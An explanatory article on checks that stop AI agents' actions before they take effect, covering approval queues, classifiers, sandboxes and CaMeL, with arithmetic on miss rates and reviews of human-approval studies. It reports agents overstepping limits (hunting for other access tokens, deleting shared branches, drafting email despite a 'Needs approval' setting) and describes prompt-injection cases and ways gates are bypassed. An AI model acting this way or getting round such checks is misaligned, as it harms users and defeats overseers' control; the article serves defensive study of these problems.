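# Checking AI agents' actions before they take effect

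## What an output gate is and where it sits

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by using tools in a loop. Depending on its tools, it can run commands on a computer, change files, send email or move money, and it can work for hours with nobody watching. An output gate is any check that can stop, hold or change one of these actions before it takes effect. The check may be a person who allows or refuses the action, a second model that judges it, a separate copy of the files where changes wait for inspection, or a delay during which someone can cancel the action.

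Most of the public detail about output gates comes from coding agents, in particular Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both at first relied on the user to approve risky commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an option OpenAI added in April 2026 that lets a second model answer approval requests instead of the user. Anthropic went further in August, when *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a model would review actions on most subscription plans unless the user chose otherwise.

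### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex runs. An ordinary program, called the harness, sends the user's request and standing instructions to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out the tool call, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. An agent could make hundreds of tool calls before control returns to the user, so a check that takes a few seconds per call can add minutes of delay.

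In an example from Anthropic's guide to the loop, a user asks Claude Code to fix some failing tests. The model requests a test run, which shows three failures. It then requests the contents of two files, an edit to one of them, and a second test run, and finally reports that the tests pass. Of these five tool calls, only the edit is meant to change anything.

The model only produces text, and the harness acts on it. A gate checks each tool call after the harness has received it and before the harness carries it out. Anthropic's toolkit for developers lets them attach their own code at this point. Code that runs before a tool call can block or modify it, whereas Anthropic suggests using code that runs afterwards for jobs like keeping an audit trail. If a check blocks the call, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's output. It then typically tries a different approach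 or reports that it could not proceed. The loop can therefore continue after a refusal, and the model's next proposal may be better or may be another way to get the same result.

### How a gate differs from training and from logs

Training and instructions change what the model proposes. A gate changes which proposals run. Anthropic draws this line in its documentation of permission rules: instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do, but the harness enforces the rules, and nothing in the prompt alters what the harness allows. The practical value of this is that a gate still operates on the occasion when training has failed. (A gate that is itself a model can fail in model-like ways, of course, so this independence is strongest for fixed rules.)

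Reviewing logs after an agent acts can't prevent the action, though it can limit the consequences. OpenAI monitors the coding agents its own staff use, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor reviews interactions within 30 minutes of completion. That is quick for an investigation but too late to stop an agent from posting a password on a public website. The same article notes that faster review could eventually allow checks before agents act.

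For some actions, reviewing them afterwards is enough. Claude Code has a mode that lets the agent edit project files freely and the user review the changes later, which is reasonable where version control keeps the earlier text. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026), a review of how developers build the software around models, reports that some production systems require approval before an action, some rely on review afterwards, and some let the agent run alone until a risk signal brings in a person. The choice mostly depends on how easily someone can undo the action.

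### Four kinds of gate

An approval queue holds each proposed action until a person allows or refuses it. In Claude Code, the person sees a short description, the exact command and a few possible answers, including an option to stop being asked about commands of that form. Few systems send every action to the queue. Huang and Zhou (2026) describe the usual order in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*. Fixed rules first block actions that are never acceptable, other rules allow those that are clearly low-risk, and the person decides on the rest. This filtering is meant to limit approval fatigue, the decline in attention as someone answers many requests.

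An action classifier is a model that decides, in place of a person, whether an action may run. It may be a separate model or a separate call to the agent's own model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that judges each action from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The system also needs a rule for when the classifier gives no usable answer. Codex does not run the action if the classifier times out or returns an unreadable verdict.

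Staging lets the agent keep working in a separate copy of the system. The reviewer then sees a preview of the combined result and either commits it to the real system or discards it. This way, they judge a finished set of changes instead of a series of commands, some of which make little sense alone.

A hold period is a set delay between the decision to act and the effect, during which someone can cancel the action. For example, some email programs let users undo a message for a few seconds after pressing "send". Unlike an approval queue, which blocks an action until someone approves it, a hold period lets the action go ahead if nobody responds.

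### What a sandbox takes off the gate

A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files, programs and network that an agent can reach. It does not judge individual actions, so it is not a gate in the sense used here, but it largely determines how many actions a gate has to check. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that in Codex, the sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. By default, Codex on a user's own machine has no network access and can write only in the current workspace. Commands that stay within those limits run without review, and only requests to cross them go to a person or to the reviewing model.

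The boundary has to cover both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with open network access could send out the user's private login keys, and an agent with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox and gain network access that way.

The big advantage of a sandbox over every gate is that it doesn't depend on anyone judging an action correctly. For this reason, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic argues for hard limits on files, network and execution, and against relying only on permission prompts or safeguards in the model. But the same article mentions failures along network routes that the company had deliberately left open. A sandbox also covers only the tools it wraps. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies to the built-in tool for running commands,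 while external tools that the user connects have to supply their own protection. An agent can also do harm inside the workspace, for example by overwriting a day's unsaved work.

The larger limitation, I would guess for most users, is that useful work often lies outside the boundary.

An agent needs network access to publish a change, answer a customer or book a flight, but any access that allows this work also creates actions that need a gate.

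### Why an agent proposes a dangerous action

Anthropic's engineers list four reasons, drawing partly on an internal log of incidents.

The reason they discuss most is overeagerness. The agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but takes a step the user would not have approved. In one logged case, an agent met a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching settings files for other access tokens it could use. Such overreach, meaning action beyond what the user asked for or authorised, is hard to catch because it looks like ordinary problem-solving and involves no hostile plan.

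An honest mistake involves a wrong belief about what an action will affect. For example, the agent may mistake a shared database for a test copy, or someone else's branch for its own. One user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a web page, file or other source that the agent reads, and the agent follows them instead of the user's request.

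Last, the model may be misaligned, meaning it pursues a goal of its own. The engineers wrote that they were not seeing this in practice at the time, though they evaluate every model for it before release. They tuned their classifier to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes, for which they had real examples.

They also point out that blocking the action is the right defence in all four cases. A gate doesn't have to diagnose the cause. But what a reviewer needs in order to judge well depends on the cause. To catch an honest mistake, the reviewer has to know the fact that the agent got wrong, such as who owns the job. With prompt injection, a reviewing model that reads the planted text could be misled by it too, which is one reason Anthropic withholds tool outputs from its classifier.

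### Misses, false alarms, coverage and reversibility

A gate's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Because these are shares of different groups, you can't calculate one from the other, and a gate that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. Both rates also depend on how someone sorted the actions into dangerous and harmless, and the command alone is often not enough to decide that. For example, an agent that overwrites a branch's shared history is overreaching if the user only said "clean up the repo", but not if the user asked for the overwrite. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat these two requests differently.

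Coverage is the share of dangerous actions that reach the gate. It is easy to overlook because testing the gate doesn't reveal the actions that bypass it. For example, a Claude Code user can require a prompt for every command that begins with "git push", which sends changes to a shared server. If an option comes between "git" and "push", the command doesn't match the rule, so that prompt never appears. Rules that allow commands can instead match too many. A narrow permission to run one script may also allow a destructive option that the rule's author didn't think of.

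Reversibility is how fully and easily someone can restore the earlier state. Anthropic used a severity scale from 0 to 10 when it compared real sessions. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. That scale combines the size of the harm with whether it can be undone. Huang and Zhou treat the two separately, which seems better for deciding where to put a gate. For example, sending an email with a typo is trivial but irreversible, while deleting a customer database is very serious but may be reversible within the hour from a fresh backup.

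### One request at four gates

A case from Anthropic's incident log shows how the gates differ. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". In Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, a branch is a named line of work. Developers keep branches on their own machines, and a team also keeps branches on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's engineers give this as an action to block, since the request was vague, the deletion destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. (How irreversible is a matter of luck. A colleague who still has a copy of a branch can put it back.)

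With an approval queue, the user who typed the request would see the delete command and a one-line description of it. This has the advantage that the user knows what "old branches" meant. But the command might contain only the pattern and not the names of the branches it matches, and the user may not know which of them a colleague still needs. The description would also sound like what the user had just asked for, so they could easily approve it out of habit. In an experiment Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers, most approved a plainly dangerous command.

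An action classifier in Anthropic's design would receive the user's request to "clean up old branches" and the delete command, but not the list of branches that the server returned. Simon Willison, a software developer, published default rules for auto mode that list deleting remote branches as a destructive action. The current rules also require the user to have named the specific target. If the classifier blocked the command, the agent would receive the reason and the user would receive a notice and could then approve the deletion. The classifier could still treat the request as consent, and the command would then run without anyone seeing it first. It could also block a deletion that the user had intended, which would lead to an interruption or another attempt.

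Staging would show the user a list of the branches about to be deleted, ideally with the author and date of the last change to each. This list is far easier to judge than a pattern. But the branches are on a server, which a copy of the user's own files does not include. The staging system would need a stand-in for the server, or would have to record the deletion and send it later. Even then, the preview can go out of date. If a colleague adds work to an "old" branch after the user has read the list, committing the deletion removes work that the user never saw.

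With a hold period, the branches would stay in place for, say, a day after the planned deletion was announced. The notice could go to everyone who had worked on them, including people who had no part in the original conversation and are the most likely to object. It protects them only if they read it in time, so a developer who is on holiday that day loses the branch. An agent may also plan its next steps as if the branches were already gone.

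## What calculation shows about errors, coverage and waiting

Some facts about gates follow from arithmetic alone, whether the reviewer is a developer or a model. Arithmetic can show which improvements would help, but not how good a particular gate is. Every rate, cost and volume in the worked examples is an assumption unless it is attributed to a named source.

### Why a better reviewer cannot repair poor coverage

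Let c be a gate's coverage, and let r be the share of the dangerous actions reaching it that it catches. The gate stops a share c·r of all dangerous actions, so the share that runs is

1 − c·r

If 80% of dangerous actions reach the gate and it catches 83% of them, it stops about 66% and the other 34% run. With a perfect reviewer, 20% would still run because they never reach the gate. With the same imperfect reviewer but no bypasses, 17% would run. In general, the share of dangerous actions stopped is coverage (the share that reach the gate) multiplied by the catch rate. If a one-point gain in either takes the same effort, raising the lower one stops more dangerous actions.

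The formula optimistically treats c as fixed. After a refusal, the agent may try a route that bypasses the gate, so coverage measured on ordinary work could overstate coverage after a block. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for enforcing rules on agents, requires full coverage. No action may have a path around the checks, and a hidden path counts as a violation even if nothing harmful has used it. Besanson would verify this by inspecting every path from the agent to its tools.

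The risk also grows with repeated attempts. If an agent makes n dangerous attempts and the gate's mistakes are independent, the chance that it stops all of them is (c·r)ⁿ. With full coverage (c = 1) and an 83% catch rate (r = 0.83), four attempts give a 53% chance that at least one runs. Two gates in a row that each miss 17% of dangerous actions would together miss about 3% if their mistakes were independent, but 17% if they missed the same actions. The combined miss rate is probably closer to 17% when two reviewers read the same misleading description.

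### When danger is rare, most blocks are wrong

If 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous, a gate with a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate catches about 8 of them. It also blocks about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions, so only about one in six of its roughly 48 blocks is correct.

In general, if a share d of actions is dangerous and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of blocks that are right (the gate's precision) is

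d·r / (d·r + (1 − d)·f)

When d is tiny, the share of blocks that are correct depends far more on f than on r. Even if the gate missed nothing, only one block in five would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate f tenfold, to 0.04%, would make about two in three correct.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that watches computers for break-ins. It assumes a small site with a million log records and two break-ins a day, each break-in leaving ten records. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore every alarm, but did not measure this.

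The same arithmetic applies to published results for AI agents. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that read the record of a finished session and flag signs of prompt injection. One detector scored 0.879 on a common measure for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, it would have raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. By the formula above, its precision would be about 80% on a test set that was half attacks. This matters in practice because attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples in the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited. They also found that precision at the 2% rate ranged from about 4% to 12%, depending on how many harmless sessions looked suspicious.

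A gate may still be well worth having if only one in six of its blocks is correct. If each of the 40 wrong blocks takes a minute of the user's time, the user loses about five minutes for each dangerous action stopped. That is a small loss if one of those actions would have deleted a production database. But if the user gets into the habit of overriding every block, the gate no longer prevents the 8 dangerous actions.

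### When asking a person is worth it

A person's attention is expensive, so a system needs some way to decide which actions deserve it. A simple rule is to interrupt the person when

p·L·r > k

Here p is the chance that the action does harm, L is the loss if it does, r is the chance that the person catches it, and k is the loss from asking, including the delay to the agent.

Suppose an agent's action has a 1% chance of losing $1,000, and asking a person to review it costs $2. If the reviewer would catch 80% of harmful actions, asking saves $8 on average, so it is worthwhile. If the reviewer would catch only 10%, asking saves $1 on average, which is less than it costs. Asking becomes worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeds 0.25% for a reviewer who catches 80%, or 2% for one who catches 10%.

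A low catch rate weakens the case for asking a human to approve an action, but it doesn't make the action any less dangerous, so it isn't a reason to let the action run unchecked. The money for human approval is better spent on other measures, such as blocking the action outright, narrowing the agent's permissions, or redesigning the request so that the danger is easier to see.

The catch rate probably also depends on how often the system asks for approval. For example, a person might catch 80% of dangerous requests when they see 20 requests a day, but only 20% when they see 200. If the 20 riskiest-looking requests include half of the dangerous ones, asking only about those 20 stops 40% of dangerous actions, while asking about all 200 stops 20%. Real reviewers' catch rates may not fall this steeply. To measure them, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slipping known-bad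 actions into the approval stream and counting how many the reviewers catch under their normal load.

The case for review is stronger when errors spread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose unreviewed errors make later errors more harmful, and assumes review is fully effective. If errors don't spread, the best policy is to review every action when the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of review, and none otherwise. If errors do spread, reviewing only some actions can be best. In one example, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions, even though the expected harm per action is a third of the cost of review.

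The burden of asking also varies, because one person may supervise several agents. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model agents that lack some information and can search for it, ask the person, or continue with other work. They show that no method that ranks questions by considering each agent separately is always optimal, because answering one question delays the others. They also find that asking early can be better when an agent has other work left, because the answer may arrive while it works. In 864 simulated cases, their method of coordinating the agents cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. They note that the computer scientist Eric Horvitz argued for weighing costs and benefits this way in 1999. The paper's model assumes that the person always answers correctly, which is more reasonable for a question about preferences than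 for approval of an obscure command.

### How waiting grows with the load

The simplest model of an approval queue has one reviewer, requests that arrive at random, and review times that are mostly short but occasionally long (an exponential distribution). If the reviewer can handle μ requests an hour and λ arrive, the mean time in the queue and under review is

1/(μ − λ) hours

A reviewer who spends an average of one minute on each request can handle 60 an hour. When 30 requests arrive an hour, a request takes 2 minutes from arrival to decision. At 54 an hour, it takes 10 minutes, so an 80% increase in load makes the delay five times as long. At 60 an hour, the queue grows without limit. This happens because requests come in bursts, and a reviewer can't use idle time from a quiet spell to handle requests that arrive later.

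| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to a decision | Share that take over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | 0.7% |
| 45 | 75% | 4 minutes | 8% |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes | 37% |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes | 61% |

The spread of review times matters as well as the average. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard, more general formula for the wait before review begins:

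(b/(1 − b)) × ((1 + v)/2) × mean review time

Here b is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and v is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean. The exponential model has v = 1, which gives a 9-minute wait before the one-minute review at 54 requests an hour. If every review took exactly a minute, v would be 0 and the wait would halve to 4.5 minutes. If most approvals took seconds but a few needed an investigation, v might be 4 and the wait would be 22.5 minutes, even though the average review would still take one minute.

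A reviewer under pressure can shorten the queue by looking less carefully. At 54 requests an hour, spending 43 seconds on each instead of 60 would cut the mean time from request to decision from 10 minutes to 2. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be rational. Their reviewer checks an AI's draft only if the risk of an error exceeds a threshold, which equals the cost of reviewing time divided by the product of the loss from an error and the effectiveness of review. This has the same form as the rule for when to ask, except that the cost of the reviewer's time now rises with the queue. In one of their numerical examples, riskier drafts become more common, the queue gets longer, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%, so the reviewer lets more questionable drafts through unchecked.

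The simple model is too pessimistic in one respect. An agent that stops to wait for approval sends no further requests, so a person with five such agents never has more than five requests in the queue. Delays then leave agents idle instead of making the queue longer. The queue can grow past five if agents continue with other work while they wait, or start more agents.

Besanson argues that each request should have a deadline, and that the system should treat the request as refused if nobody answers by then. In one example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager. In the simple model with 54 requests an hour, 37% of requests would take longer than that. The real share would be lower, because expired requests leave the queue and shorten it for the rest. If the system instead approved requests that ran out of time, coverage would fall whenever the reviewer was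 busy, and an agent could get a bad action through by sending many requests.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proves that if review time stays constant while demand grows at a steady rate, either the share of work that people review must fall towards zero or the backlog must grow without limit. A team that can just review everything today would review about 3% after five years if the work doubled every year. The team could hire more reviewers or, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests, slow the agents down and pause the less important ones. Otherwise, it would have to rely more on automated gates.

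### What a fixed rule can guarantee

A gate can do better than a low miss rate for actions that someone can describe exactly in advance. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes a "Command Gate" with a finite list of action types, such as reading a document or sending an email. The model can only propose an action from the list, with its details filled in. A program with no language model in it then applies fixed rules to the action and its context, such as the user's identity, and returns "allow" or "deny". Another trusted program carries out the action only if the result is "allow".

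They prove that no output from the model, even if an attacker has manipulated it, can cause an action to run if the action is off the list or the rules deny it. This is because every action has to pass through the checker, which always gives the same answer for the same action and context. The checker doesn't use the model's explanations, however persuasive they are. In the coverage formula, c and r are both 1 for forbidden actions, so the share that runs is zero.

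The result follows almost directly from its assumptions, but making them true takes hard engineering work. Every action must pass through the checker, the checker must have no bugs, and the information it uses must be reliable. For example, a rule against emailing confidential text can be no more reliable than the labels that mark text as confidential. The theorem also covers only what the rules forbid, which may be less than their author intended.

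Even a perfect implementation doesn't prevent harm through permitted actions. Bhattarai and Vu note that someone with permission to send email can still send a harmful email. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that a series of steps can leak data even if each step is allowed. Tallam proposes that the checker keep track of the session, so that an agent that has read confidential material is no longer allowed to send anything outside the company. This catches more leaks, but it also blocks harmless messages for the rest of the session, and someone still has to think of the dangerous combination beforehand.

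Fixed rules are also very fast. The core of Tallam's checker decides in a few millionths of a second. Besanson argues that checks during a run should not call another language model at all, since this adds delay and the second model can be unpredictable too. That seems too strict for an agent with a broad job. When the user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", a fixed rule could have forbidden all deletions on the shared server, or allowed deletion only of branches with no changes for a year, but it couldn't have worked out which branches the user meant. Ambiguous requests like this one still need to be checked by a person or a model, and both make errors.

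### CaMeL and the origin of data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind (2025), uses fixed rules to defend against prompt injection. One model plans the task. It receives the user's request but no outside content, and writes a short program specifying which tools to use and in what order. A second model, which has no tools, handles text from emails, web pages and files. An interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and can check that origin against security policies before each tool call.

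Suppose a user asks an agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, but an attacker has hidden an instruction in the applicant records to email the records to an outside address. The hidden text may spoil the summary, but it can't add an email step to a program that the planning model has already written. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that checking where data came from can also stop leaks that a sandbox would allow. A sandbox that permits email lets through a plausible email full of stolen data, while CaMeL can refuse to send data from a private source.

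The latest results come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which tested teams of agents on office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. Across five models, prompt injections succeeded in an average of 12.9% of runs without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the test without CaMeL, although the researchers warn that attackers who adapt to a model have beaten every leading model in other tests. CaMeL lowered the success rate on a separate set of industrial tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

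The remaining attacks got through because CaMeL's protection stopped at the boundary between agents. In a demonstration similar to the example above, one agent included the summary in its instructions to another. The second agent's planning model treated the hidden text as a request from its user, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. No attack in their test succeeded after that change.

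They ran this without any of CaMeL's security policies, so their figures leave out some of the drawbacks of full protection. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching the policies on halved CaMeL's success at a set of banking tasks. They also found gaps in how it tracks secrets. For instance, a program might change a setting only if an account balance is low. An unchanged setting then reveals that the balance is high, but CaMeL doesn't mark the setting as secret. CaMeL has no formal proof that its tracking is sound. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with computer-checked proofs. It did about as well on the tasks as CaMeL without its policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

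CaMeL's policies also apply mainly to one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that they can't easily express rules about a whole run, such as a requirement that some step eventually happen.

A bigger limitation for everyday use is that separating the plan from outside data does little to prevent overreach or honest mistakes. If a user asks it to "clean up old branches", CaMeL's planning model could write a program that deletes every old branch on the shared server. No attacker or planted text is involved, so the program would run unless someone had already made a rule against such deletions.

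## Experiments with people who approve agents' actions

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 measured the share of dangerous actions that people catch when they supervise an agent, or a closely related quantity. Comparable figures from four of the studies range from 14% to 76%.

### How products ask for approval

Users of different products see very different approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 59 papers, 21 products and 26 security plugins available by April 2026. Fifteen of the products asked users to approve actions while the agent ran, but only five of the papers proposed a way to do this.

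In most products, users approve or reject one command or tool call at a time. Users of Devin, a coding agent, instead approve a plan before it starts work and review the code at the end. Other systems request approval for a batch of related actions, a set of file changes or a wider permission, such as access to another folder. Approving more at once means fewer requests, but a plan may leave out a detail that turns out to be dangerous. People seem to engage more with plans. In Anthropic's usage data, users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of single permission requests.

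Products also differ in when they request approval. Some do so before every action, while others do so only when an action would leave the sandbox, match a dangerous pattern or fall under a rule the user wrote. Microsoft's Agent Framework lets an agent request approval when its confidence is low.

Permission settings don't always do what they appear to do. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude still created an email draft without asking. Asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. An unsent draft is harmless, but the same behaviour with a riskier tool would lower the gate's coverage.

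The simplest approval request lets the user choose "allow" or "deny". Many products add an option to remember the answer, for the session or permanently. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the user edit the action before it runs. Remembering answers saves time, but each remembered "allow" widens what the agent can do without asking, and users rarely narrow it again. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw a session's access to a folder after granting it.

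Some approval requests show little more than "Allow this action?", and many coding agents show the raw command. A few products explain the risk, and file edits often include a comparison of the old and new text. Wang and colleagues point out that the rarer kinds of request have the most informative previews, while single commands, which make up most requests, come with the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives "python3 setup.py" as an example of a short command that looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Of the 290 reports it analyses, 31 involved requests that showed a command without its effect on the user's files.

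Products also try to ask for approval less often. Besides remembering answers, they can approve everything inside a sandbox or let the user turn approvals off. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84%. RTBAS, a research system, estimates the risk of each action and asks only about the risky ones. In its developers' test, it stopped every targeted attack with a 2% loss in usefulness. Wang and colleagues found no product that had adopted this method by April. They also wrote that no product let a model alone decide whether an action was safe, but this stopped being true when Anthropic changed its default in August.

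### One dangerous command among routine requests

In the largest experiment on approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals.

The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's action classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

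Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the person approved and allowed 6 that the person refused. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both a tester and the classifier, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. This would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. So the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because those commands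 looked more ordinary.

A person behind a classifier might add more than these results suggest. The testers answered every request themselves, and someone who saw only the few requests that a classifier flagged as doubtful might read them more carefully.

The experiment has other limits. The testers' own files were not at risk. A command swapped in by a script may also fit the task less well than a real mistake would, which could make it easier for both the person and the classifier to catch. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, or how many harmless requests the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. The drop after 50 requests looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. Testers who had already got through 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start.

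Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It used the study to justify making the classifier the default in Claude Code, and in the same announcement it promoted the feature by reporting that business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes. In October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Willison accepted that people approve requests out of habit, but he noted that the classifier still let through 11% of the commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection. The tester study also needs to be repeated independently.

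Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if people check much more carefully when they know the stakes are high, which this experiment did not test.

### When a model picks out the doubtful actions

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied a different kind of user. The 113 participants had no software background, and they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach:

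- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading the user's bank transactions
- reading the user's private messages
- posting publicly that the user was travelling

Every request described the action in plain language. Thirty-four participants decided on all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the overreach. For another 44, a model had sorted the actions beforehand, so eight ran automatically and the participants decided on the other ten. They blocked 53.9%. The remaining 35 wrote standing rules before the day began and blocked about 40%.

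People who decided on all the actions allowed 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the overreach, so they were not simply clicking "allow" on everything.

The model flagged all seven overreach actions and three necessary ones, including the ride to the airport. Blocking everything it flagged would have stopped all the overreach but left the user without a ride. The system instead asked the person about each flagged action. People approved 142 of the 308 overreach requests, so the combined check missed 46% of the overreach, although the model had flagged all of it.

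The wording of the requests may have contributed. Participants knew that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, but each request described the action neutrally and did not mention that the user had never asked for it. Saying so might have led to more refusals, though Yan did not test this.

Some of the approvals were also reasonable. Among participants who decided on every action, 88% allowed the call to the airport, which few people would object to, while 21% allowed the public post. Excluding the airport call raises this group's blocking rate from 60% to 68%. Yan classified actions by whether the assigned task called for them, so a participant who was happy to pay for travel insurance counts as having missed an action outside the task.

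An older study of browser agents, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), shows a similar pattern. The researchers built websites with 16 manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked consent box or a question with a confusing double negative. Twenty-two people each completed eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites on a person's behalf.

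Averaged across the designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time when supervising. They did better with the agent on ten designs and worse on two, and on the other four everyone avoided the manipulation either way. (Tang and colleagues report an improvement on 14 of the 16, which counts the four ties.)

Much of this improvement probably came from the agent. In an earlier part of the study, Operator had avoided 11 of the designs without help and stopped to ask the user at the other five. Supervised runs went worst on those five, with avoidance rates from 25% to 82%. One of these sites made an optional account look compulsory, and 25% of supervisors avoided registering, compared with 40% of people who worked alone.

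Supervising also narrowed what people looked at. Two participants inspected only the browser tab the agent had opened and missed the alternatives in other tabs. When Tang and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything manipulative, 66% of answers were "no" after supervised tasks, compared with 59% after tasks people did alone. Supervisors often avoided a trick without noticing it, because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected.

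These figures are rough because each avoidance rate comes from about 11 people. Participants also watched a recording of the agent instead of a live run, and letting the video play counted as approval, which is a weaker form of consent than clicking a button.

### Standing rules that postpone the decision

The participants who wrote rules did worst in Yan's study. This is surprising, because a rule can stop an action even if nobody notices it. These participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow".

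Participants therefore made most decisions themselves during the day. Under the rules, they received 199 requests about overreach and approved 133 of them (67%). "Allow" rules let another 15 overreach actions run, and "never" rules blocked 31.

Selection partly explains the 67% approval rate, because participants who had chosen "never" for a category saw no requests in it. But selection can't explain the whole rate. Even if we count the 31 automatic blocks as refusals, 60% of the overreaching actions ran, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. Perhaps writing rules made participants feel they had already dealt with the danger. Yan's data can't confirm this, and participants in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control.

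Participants also sometimes approved requests that conflicted with their earlier answers. Before the simulated day, they judged two examples from each category. In 56 cases, a participant answered "never" to a matching example, later chose "ask" as the rule, and then received a request for the overreach action. Participants approved 24 of these requests.

The broad categories help explain why participants chose "ask". Choosing "never" for spending would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the ride to the airport. Breadth doesn't explain the choices about private information, where 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" even though "never" would not have blocked any necessary action. But participants couldn't have known that when they chose. Narrower rules, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted recipients, might lead more people to decide in advance instead of choosing "ask".

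Assignment to groups was only partly random. Yan first assigned people at random and then recruited extra participants for the rules group alone. Among the people assigned at random, the rules group's blocking rate was 25 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on every action. The gap was 20 points in the full sample, so the extra recruits did not create it. However, the random groups were very uneven, with only 16 people in the rules group and 34 and 44 in the other two. If more people gave up when they had to write rules first, those who stayed may not be comparable with the other groups.

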